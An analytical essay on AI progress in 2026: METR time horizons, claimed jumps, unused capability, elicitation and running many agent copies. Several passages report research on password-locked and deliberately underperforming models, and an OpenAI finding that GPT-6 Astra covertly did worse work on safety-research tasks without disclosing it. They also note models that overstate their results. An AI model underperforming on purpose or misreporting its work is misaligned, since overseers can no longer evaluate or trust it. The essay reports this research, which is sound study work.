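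METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did less well on them. Models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, and rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models rated the arguments less well than people did. The newest models had improved, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can come close to METR's standard and still not be useful to its researchers.

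Two grades a year apart don't show whether judgement improves smoothly or in jumps. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The question matters because choosing a research direction takes judgement, and nobody can quickly check the choice. If models improve at judgement much more slowly than at coding, the tenfold yearly growth describes only part of what a research project needs.

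### What time horizons can and can't measure

METR's chart has had an unusual influence on opinion about AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share it with the implication that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, although the benchmark covers software engineering. Critics have objected to the human completion times it is based on, its use of hours as a unit and the kind of work it includes.

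METR had timed people on only a few of its longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's times are all too long by the same proportion, the horizons are too, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

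Human time may also not track difficulty evenly across the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty for AI barely rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This could have exaggerated progress while the best models were in the flat range. They had passed it by early 2025, so it can't explain the later gains, and correcting for it makes the recent acceleration, if anything, more striking.

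The most serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the resulting horizons at 80% reliability as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 and 33 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections imply.

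Some of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself. METR didn't measure the longer horizons directly; they are projections from another index. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible as described, an objection that Naam takes up. If a fifth of the requests in every band of task length were impossible, no model could score above 80% in any band. But a 30-fold gap is far larger than the errors ErnestScribbler found in the human times, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The horizon on checkable tasks is therefore a poor estimate of how much office work a model can do alone. Four months of data from one company is too little to show that progress on real work has a different long-run pace.

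METR has responded mainly by changing the test. Its enlarged January 2026 collection had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the uncertainty range from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, though METR still called the range very wide. The November judgement tasks partly answer the complaint about realism, but there are few of them. Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Most of the human times in the new collection are again estimates.

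### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

The strongest candidate for a jump in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills that Anthropic announced on 7 April but did not release to the public. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview came two months after Claude Opus 4.6 but represented about six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks.

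Anthropic's estimate of how much its models' progress has sped up depends on when it assumes the trend changed. If the change came with Opus 4.5, in late 2025, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it came with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The 67.4 figure is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only two months and depends almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview.

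Some of the gain could be due to chance, and some to Anthropic catching up with the industry. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index, and outside estimates that convert Mythos Preview's score to that scale put it close to the industry-wide trend. Todd suggests that the two indices may disagree because Anthropic's contains more agentic and coding tasks. A reader commenting on the essay gives a simpler explanation, that the converted score uses the same Anthropic data but compares it with models from OpenAI and Google. If the reader is right, Mythos Preview was a jump for Anthropic but not for the industry.

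A larger training run is another plausible cause. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, so Todd infers that it is about five times as large. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, returned to the older trend. This fits with size having produced most of the difference, because Anthropic could presumably apply what it learned from Mythos Preview before it finished Opus 4.7. A gain from size would be new ability produced by extra compute, so it would not be evidence that older models had latent abilities.

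AI-assisted research fits the timing poorly as an explanation, though it would have the largest consequences, because better models could speed up research further. Making six months of progress in two would require the whole research process to run three times as fast. Anthropic's researchers had Opus 4.6 and earlier models to help build Mythos Preview, and in an informal survey their median estimate was that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. Todd thinks even that is too high, and research also needs compute, which more productive staff don't supply. Anthropic attributed the advance to human research and said that AI had given no significant help, though it withheld the details.

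Todd also considered whether models had begun to learn general planning and error-correction skills that work on tasks of any length, so that a model able to do multi-week tasks could soon do multi-month ones. Another reader objected that being able to deliver a large feature alone doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a million-line project. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up and an unusually large training run, but could not rule out any of the others.

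Later models have made a pure jump less likely. In November, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the scores well. Opus 5.5, from a smaller class of model, has since come close to the Mythos line. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may have trained its smaller models on the larger one's output, which would spread a single jump over several later releases and make it look like a faster trend. Because the margins of error are wide, dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise.

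### Sudden or merely unexpected

People often call a gain sudden when they mean that they did not expect it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR, provides a well-recorded example. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year.

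Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

Opus 4.6 surprised a specialist within weeks, but it was only slightly ahead of the trend. At a doubling every 3.6 months, growth from 5 hours to 12 takes about four and a half months. Opus 4.6 arrived after two and a half, roughly two months early. That lead is well within the 95% confidence interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 80% reliability, Todd notes, the model was on the trend or slightly below it. Cotra's forecast had relied mostly on the slower long-run pace and gave only a little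 weight to the chance that progress had sped up. The surprise came mainly from underestimating a faster trend that had already begun.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the median of Cotra's original January forecast and far below the revised guess. The figure and the forecasts are not strictly comparable, because the tasks had since changed and Cotra had warned that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the best models by the end of the year. Still, the measured horizons do not support the idea that the January forecast was several times too low.

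A jump in capability need not surprise everyone. A company that trains a model five times the size of its last one has good reason to expect a leap, while outsiders who don't know about the training run see it only when the model appears. How much warning people get depends on what developers disclose as well as on how steadily capabilities improve.

Smooth progress could look abrupt when agents cross a future threshold. Cotra argues that long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Several people can build different parts of a month-long software project in parallel, but they couldn't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. If the same holds for agents, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some copies of the model managing others. The length of the projects agents could usefully take on would then jump, even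 though their measured time horizon had grown at a constant rate.

Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months, or about 330 working hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to 330 in about 13 months, although an agent would then still fail at the planning half the time.

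## How much unused ability do today's models hold?

Agents have improved quickly since 2024, but the pace doesn't show how much unused ability today's models hold. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so researchers argue from indirect evidence, and in 2025 they disagreed widely about what that evidence showed.

### The dispute of 2025

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, argued in 2025 that the leading models probably had large untapped abilities. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after OpenAI released it, by trying prompts, building scaffolds and studying the model's internals. This work takes time, so AI companies have to choose between studying their existing models and building the next one. Alfour thought they overwhelmingly chose to build. A company that found all the abilities it could in each model before building the next would leave a much smaller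 overhang. Alfour added that people tend to treat unknown abilities as if they didn't exist, so they usually underestimate what models can do.

Critics asked for an example of a useful task that current models failed at but could do with better methods. One proposed testing whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match today's models if people applied every known method to them. Alfour answered that failing to think of an example proves little, because three years earlier nobody could have listed the methods of 2025 either. That answer is fair, but it makes the claim very hard to refute.

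The most detailed reply claimed that reinforcement learning had already brought out most of the easily reached abilities, at least on tasks like those used in training and at similar inference budgets, so the overhang had probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. It also claimed that spending far more on inference might let a model match those of 6 to 12 months later, though at an impractical cost, and that models might still perform well below their ability on messy tasks, where success is hard to check.

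Others in the discussion backed the point about messy tasks with Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop. The shop did badly, and Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on a lack of scaffolding, such as careful prompts and easier business tools. In coding, however, there seemed to be little unused ability for better scaffolding to release. Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% on a standard set of software repairs with only a command line, against 74% in a fuller scaffold. The critic who gave those figures conceded that reasoning models had exposed an overhang in post-training, and that nobody knew how much of it was left.

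### How the claims fared in 2026

The claim about reinforcement learning has held up fairly well at ordinary budgets. Greenblatt had noted in August 2025 that greatly expanding this training did not produce a very large jump, which is what one would expect if the easiest gains had already been made.

According to *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of best guesses about the field at the start of April, models could often complete checkable tasks that would take the best human experts many months. This required a partly custom scaffold and a lot of inference, but cost much less than the human work. The essay's estimate of the best public models' time horizon on METR's tasks, at 80% reliability, was a bit over an hour. The two figures measure different things, but the wide gap suggests that standard tests missed a good deal of what models could do with large budgets.

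According to the essay, models also had unused ability in those big scaffolds, because developers had not targeted their reinforcement learning at this kind of setup. Models became convinced that something was impossible, gave poor instructions to the copies they delegated to, or made excuses for dropping a task. Adding a person who knew little about the project could help substantially. The essay offers little argument for these guesses, but the faults are specific and look like the kind that more training could fix.

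The estimate for heavy inference depends on the task. In AISI's simulated network attack, a tenfold increase in the token budget produced gains of up to 59%. If new models improved at a steady rate, that equals about five months of progress, just below the critic's range. In AISI's medical conversations, extra tokens added almost nothing. For huge engineering projects with a clear test of success, the April guesses imply far more than a year.

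Some of the largest gains of 2026 probably had little to do with elicitation. To explain OpenAI's progress that year, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March with a model known as Spud, and then used spare hardware for several larger runs in quick succession. On that account, a compute overhang produced new weights with new abilities. *My picture of the present in AI* likewise expected much of the improvement in Spud and Claude Mythos Preview to come from pretraining. If companies still need new pretraining runs for their biggest advances, they could not have easily elicited all of those abilities from older models.

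Anthropic's history is more favourable to Alfour. In a comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was late in applying reasoning training at scale, in which case its models spent about a year without a method that a competitor was already using. However, METR judged that AI assistance with research probably explained most of Anthropic's acceleration, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Even if nostalgebraist is right, large-scale reinforcement learning is hardly the light training that the definition of a capability overhang allows.

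### Ways to estimate the gap

The proposal to apply today's methods to an old model is the most direct test available. Let $M_{24}$ and $M_{26}$ be models from 2024 and 2026, and $h_{24}$ and $h_{26}$ the best set-ups known in those years. Progress in the score $S$ then splits into two parts:

$$S(M_{26},h_{26}) - S(M_{24},h_{24}) = \big[S(M_{24},h_{26}) - S(M_{24},h_{24})\big] + \big[S(M_{26},h_{26}) - S(M_{24},h_{26})\big]$$

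The first bracket is the overhang that the old model turned out to have, and the second is the contribution of the new weights. AISI's network attack gives a rough idea of their sizes. In the same 2026 set-up, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. GPT-4o can't have completed fewer than zero steps with 2024 methods, so better methods account for at most 1.7 of the 9.8 steps, and new weights account for the other 8.1.

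The split would be different if the new model were first tested in the old set-up, because newer models make better use of large budgets. A new scaffold may also work poorly with an old model, as Claude Code seems to have done with Opus 4.1, and hide an ability the model has. Most importantly, the test detects only abilities that today's methods can bring out. It measures the overhang of 2024 with hindsight, and a similar measurement for 2026 won't be possible until the methods of 2028 exist.

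A second approach compares tasks that can be checked automatically with messier ones. Developers have trained hardest on the checkable tasks, so performance on them gives a rough idea of what models might do elsewhere with equal effort. If a model can do ten-hour programming tasks but only one-hour office tasks, better elicitation could lengthen the office tasks it can do by an estimated factor of ten at most. This estimate assumes that ten hours of each kind of work are equally hard for a model. The approach also can't detect an ability that is stronger in a messy field than in a checkable one, as when a model is better at persuasion than at programming.

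Evaluators can also raise the budget and see whether scores keep climbing. This finds abilities that a model reaches by searching or retrying, but not those that need a different approach, since a model that keeps submitting the same wrong answer gains nothing from more tokens. Cost also limits the method. *My picture of the present in AI* gave a 60% chance that, within six months, a very well-built scaffold with $1 million of inference per target could find and exploit a serious flaw in one of the most important consumer programs, such as a web browser. AISI's long cyber runs averaged about $10. A budget of $1 million is nearly 17 doublings above that, so a curve fitted to cheap runs would be a poor guide to results at that budget.

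The remaining method creates a hidden ability on purpose, so that researchers know what there is to find. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the skills fully without the password. It could also recover skills in other subjects hidden behind a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked.

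Later experiments made hidden abilities harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues disrupted the model's internal activity whenever the password was missing. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team fine-tune models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team try to identify the ones that did. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a gain after fine-tuning didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

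These results are encouraging for dangerous abilities that people already have, because an evaluator who can write a few good demonstrations has a decent chance of bringing out the same skill in a model. But the method depends on good demonstrations or reliable scores, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that it may fail when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating. Deliberately hidden abilities may also be easier to recover than naturally latent ones. The locked models had used their skills fluently until someone trained them to stop, whereas a latent capability in a base model may never have worked reliably.

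### Why an oracle finds too much

The largest published estimate of unused ability comes from *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which covers 21 models and 16 benchmarks in coding, reasoning, medicine and other fields. Benchmark scores usually come from one run of one model, so they leave out questions that another model, or another try by the same model, could get right. The study therefore calculates the best result possible at each level of cost if an oracle always made the best choice among the models and their answers.

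At the same cost as each benchmark's best single model, an oracle that chose the right model for each question cut errors by 54%. When it also chose among repeated runs, it cut them by 82%. On a benchmark where the best model scores 80%, those reductions would raise the score to 90.8% and 96.4%. The oracle could also match the best single model's accuracy for 85% less money, because a cheap model is often good enough.

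No user has such an oracle, so the result overstates usable ability, as pass@k does. On a quiz with four options per question, a program that guesses at random would score 94% if an oracle picked the best of ten guesses for each question. *The Capability Frontier* includes a correction for the inflation from taking the best of several noisy results, so its figures should be less distorted than the quiz score. The selection still relies on knowing which answers are right.

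The usable gain depends on how often a real chooser picks the right answer. If a right answer is available for 96.4% of questions and the chooser finds it with probability $s$, the final score is $0.964s$. The chooser must find the available right answer about 83% of the time to match the single model that scored 80%. When a program's tests or a proof checker can verify answers, $s$ can come close to 1 and most of the gain is usable. For medical questions with no quick way to check the answer, $s$ could be low enough that the final score falls below the single model's.

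The 82% also describes a collection of models, so it does not measure the overhang of any one of them. If one model is better at law and another at chemistry, sending each question to the right one improves the results without bringing out a hidden ability in either. A company that can use both still benefits from combining them.

### What agents achieve at work

Records of real work avoid some of these problems because real tasks don't come with an answer key. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for two bands of task length. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's S-shaped curve to those rates, with each band placed at its midpoint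 on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but the 80% horizon for October is close to the one Naam uses for OpenAI. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so some of the improvement may reflect better delegation.

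The table helps check Naam's argument that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Besides the 33-fold gap for matched models, Naam reports a larger, 133-fold gap between OpenAI's figure and a projection from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the best model's 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That ratio implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes, so the arithmetic is sound if OpenAI's horizon was a little shorter then than in October.

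The 26.7-hour figure is the doubtful one. When Kinniment and colleagues tested public models in November, the longest horizon was 27 hours, but at 50% reliability. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, so the 80% horizon here would be roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, or 17 to 25 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. At 50% reliability the gap is smaller still, at 12 times (27 hours against 2.2 hours).

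The choice of reliability level also affects Naam's claim that progress at work is much slower. In the table, the 80% horizon rises by about a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubles every five months. METR's doubling time is 3.6 months, so work lags behind and the gap is growing, but much more slowly than the 80% figures suggest.

Impossible requests also affect the horizons most at high reliability. If nobody could have completed a fifth of the requests in each band, the October horizons for the rest would be 4.1 hours at 50% reliability and 44 minutes at 80%. Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a bad guide to unaided work. But 12 is a better-supported figure for the gap than 133, and even the smaller figure comes partly from comparing different tasks and different companies' models.

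If the whole 12-fold gap were unused ability, closing it would equal about 13 months of progress at METR's pace. That is a rough upper estimate for this kind of work. The true figure is probably well below it, because agents also lack things that no elicitation method could supply.

The success rates behind OpenAI's averages vary widely by task. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the lower figure as a weakness in core software engineering. That reads too much into it, since code for running a frontier model is specialised and has to be fast as well as correct. The figure is still a reason not to assume that developers have already brought out all of their models' ability in programming, the field on which they train hardest.

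The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do work outside the AI companies, using real freelance projects. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

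Two Anthropic models from the same season thus differ by a factor of two. If they ran in similar scaffolds, the difference comes mainly from the models, and poor scaffolding can't explain all of Opus 5.5's failures. The rise from 2.5% is harder to interpret because both models and scaffolds changed during the year. Rerunning the best agent of 2025 in a 2026 scaffold would show how much of the rise it could already have achieved. Some failures in the original test were corrupted or missing files, which better tools might well have prevented.

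In September 2026, AI agents showed that ordinary use may not reveal an ability at all. An RSA challenge number is the product of two secret primes, and much encryption relies on such numbers being hard to factor. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits sixteen days later with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, then ran it on idle machines.

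By the standard estimate for the best known factoring method, factoring an 896-bit number takes roughly seven times as much computation as factoring an 829-bit one. Spare hardware therefore explains a good part of the record, making it partly a case of compute overhang. Agents from two companies could do the software work in the same month, so the ability probably existed before anyone thought to use it, though it is unclear for how long. It also helps that anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying two numbers, while few office tasks are so easy to check.

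### Unused ability or missing ability?

An agent that fails at work may have the skill but lack something else it needs. A new employee with excellent references would also struggle if nobody explained how the company's systems worked. An easy way to check is to give the agent the missing documents. If it then succeeds with the same weights, the earlier failure wasn't evidence that it lacked the skill. If it still fails and a stronger model succeeds with the same documents, the first model probably did lack the skill.

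OpenAI's data on human help suggest a mixture. Its earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, found that more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If those runs would otherwise have failed, human help more than doubled the number of successes. OpenAI could announce an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days, and two months later report that agents completed only 35% of much shorter tasks alone, because the intern works under human direction.

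The content of those interventions matters more than their number. A reminder to run the tests suggests that the agent had the ability and failed to use it, and a better scaffold could issue the same reminder. If the researcher supplied the central idea, the success is largely theirs.

Judgement looks more like a missing ability than an unused one, though the evidence is thin. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained to the company's interviewers about agents' research judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped to generate key pretraining insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Better prompts may have contributed to the agent's help, but the models had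 also changed.

Training incentives make unused ability even harder to identify. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes sloppy work on hard-to-check tasks to a mix of limited ability, badly designed rewards and reasonable trade-offs between speed and care. A model that has learned to overstate its results may be able to do better work, but prompting alone often fails to elicit it. Further training might succeed, though whether that would count as elicitation depends on how much training the model needed.

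Tests can also miss an ability because the model withholds effort. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and did not disclose that it was doing worse work.

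## What do speed and parallel copies add?

However capable an agent is on its own, a company with enough hardware can make it think faster, run many copies of it and have the copies work together. Speed, number of copies and coordination need separate estimates, partly because raising one often lowers another.

### How fast one copy thinks

A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so the usual measure of its speed is output tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a hardware test at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, speeds typical of what providers offer for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so the top speed is about 54 times as fast as speech. This ratio exaggerates the difference in thinking speed, since a model may write thousands of tokens to reach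 something an expert recognizes immediately.

The same chips can run a few fast copies or many slow ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why, using the example of Kimi K2.6, another open Chinese model, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. To produce the next token, the rack has to read the model's 500 gigabytes of weights from memory. At 576 terabytes a second, this takes about 0.87 milliseconds, whether the rack is running one copy or several hundred. Adding copies therefore raises total output until calculation becomes the bottleneck, at roughly 870 copies per rack for short requests. But the rack must also read each copy's stored conversation, so every added copy slows the others a little.

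Morph's *InferenceX, explained* gives measurements for DeepSeek V4 Pro at both ends of this range. A single session on NVIDIA's B300 chips ran at 216 tokens a second. On the slightly older B200, 64 simultaneous sessions ran at 40 tokens a second each, or 2,560 in total, which is about 12 times the output at less than a fifth of the speed per session. The different chips probably explain only part of this difference, because SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* shows both producing nearly the same output, about 250 tokens a second per chip, when each user gets 75 tokens a second.

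Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that this would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. That is enough to run one copy of Opus all day and night at 58 tokens a second, for $12.50 an hour, or five copies of Kimi at the same speed, for $2.50 an hour each. These figures go out of date quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

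### From chips to agents

*Counting AGIs*, an essay from November 2024, estimates the number of copies by dividing the available computing power by the amount each copy needs. With chips as the unit, the number of agents is

$$N = G \times f \times a$$

where $G$ is the number of chips, $f$ the share of them that run agents and $a$ the number of agents per chip.

The best public figures for $a$ come from Artificial Analysis' test, which replays recorded coding sessions to measure how many a system can serve at a set speed. At 30 tokens a second per agent, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip for its GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. The true difference is probably smaller than 41-fold, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that better tuning might improve it further.

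A separate calculation by Epoch AI gives a similar result for new chips. Epoch estimates that 3.4 million of them could produce 6 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 25,000 tokens of earlier text. That is enough to run 50 agents per chip at 35 tokens a second each. With 128,000 tokens of earlier text, total output drops to 500 million tokens a second, or about four agents per chip. An agent deep into a long project therefore needs far more computing power than one that has just started.

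Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, apply this kind of arithmetic to the whole world. They estimate how many GB300-class chips manufacturers could make between 2025 and 2027, based on projected shipments of the memory they need. Those chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, or tens to hundreds of millions of copies of the most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees, so the copies of the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The estimate assumes that no chips are used for training, and it doesn't account for the quality of the agents' work. Delays in building data centres could also delay the use of some chips.

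A single company has much less compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres that they hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common older NVIDIA chip. The table shows how many agents this compute could run, assuming all the chips are GB300s.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One GB300 equals 2.5 H100s | 680,000 |
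| Share running agents | 20%, with the rest used for training and other services | 136,000 |
| Copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.5 per chip | 7.8 million |
| Copies of a top model | 11 to 57 times fewer, the ratio implied by Li and Bye | 140,000 to 690,000 |

If the stock were all H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, the last line would fall to between 8,000 and 42,000. The real stock is a mixture. A team of 10,000 top-tier agents would therefore use a few per cent of the hardware reserved for agents under the generous assumptions, and at least a quarter of it under the strict ones.

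In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The same computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, explains that the newer estimate also counts memory and communication between chips, because chips that run models often spend their time waiting for data. At 4.6 times a year, the capacity to run agents doubles every five and a half months, though Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

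### Why training leaves a lead in copies

A company that has just trained a model already owns, or rents, enough hardware to run it in great numbers. Suppose the model uses $P$ parameters for each token and learned from $D$ tokens over a time $T$. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about $6PD$ calculations and writing one token takes about $2P$. If the chips worked equally efficiently at both, the training cluster could run this many copies at $r$ tokens a second each:

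$$\frac{6PD/T}{2P \times r} = \frac{3D}{rT}$$

The number of copies that the training cluster could run doesn't depend on the model's size in this estimate, because a bigger model needs more computing power to run but also a bigger cluster to train. With 30 trillion training tokens, 90 days of training and 35 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run about 330,000 copies. The real number may be closer to a tenth of that, 33,000, because chips are much less efficient when they generate one token at a time and have to process long inputs. Reinforcement learning uses additional computing power, which would raise the number again if it meant a larger cluster.

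This compute overhang is especially useful because improvements are easy to share. People have to learn a skill one by one, but a company that improves a model's weights can load the new file into every copy. Sharing a better prompt or scaffold is even easier. A flaw in the weights spreads the same way, so all 33,000 copies may have it.

### The part that has to wait

A thousand copies rarely finish a job a thousand times sooner, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967. Say one copy would take a time of 1 to do the whole job. A share $s$ has to be done in sequence, and $N$ copies can divide the rest evenly. The job then takes $s + (1-s)/N$, so the speed-up is

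$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}$$

| Copies | 10% in sequence | 1% in sequence | 0.1% in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 9.99 | 99 | 909 |

If a job takes one copy 100 hours and 10 of those hours of work must be done in sequence, 1,000 copies can finish the other 90 hours of work in about five minutes. The job still takes slightly more than 10 hours, which is about 9.9 times faster than one copy, and no number of copies could get it below 10 hours.

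Faster thinking also shortens the sequential part. If each of the 1,000 copies thinks ten times as fast, the speed-up rises to 99. But faster thinking doesn't shorten waits on the outside world, so if half of the sequential part is spent waiting for an experiment, the speed-up is only about 18.

Amdahl's law also helps with the choice between a few fast copies and many slow ones. If the same hardware can run either one copy at 216 tokens a second or 64 copies at 40 each, as in Morph's measurements, the 64 copies finish first when less than about 17% of the job has to be done in sequence. Above that share, the single copy is faster.

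### What it costs to combine copies

Amdahl's formula leaves out the time that copies must spend reading one another's messages and merging their results. Suppose each added copy lengthens the job by 0.01% of the time one copy would need to do all of it. If 10% of the job must be done in sequence, the fastest team has about 95 copies and works 8.4 times as fast as one copy. With 1,000 copies, the speed-up falls to 5.

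*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured such drawbacks in 260 controlled set-ups, giving teams and single agents the same total computing budget. Teams whose members coordinated directly, without a central manager, did 9.2% better than single agents on web navigation, where agents can explore different pages at the same time. On planning tasks, where each step limits the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The study attributes much of the harm to splitting the budget, which left each agent too few tokens to handle its tools well. Coordination also tended to reduce performance when a single agent was already good at the task.

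When agents worked independently and nothing checked their results before they were combined, the system amplified their errors 17.2-fold. Catching mistakes before they spread can prevent much of this, but agents may then have to wait for their work to be checked.

The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also limits what the study can show about a compute overhang. An owner with spare chips can give every copy a full budget, which removes one cause of the losses. Planning would still be hard to divide, because each step depends on the result of the one before, however much hardware is available. Later models may also coordinate better than those of 2025, although *My picture of the present in AI* listed poor instructions to other copies as a common fault in April 2026.

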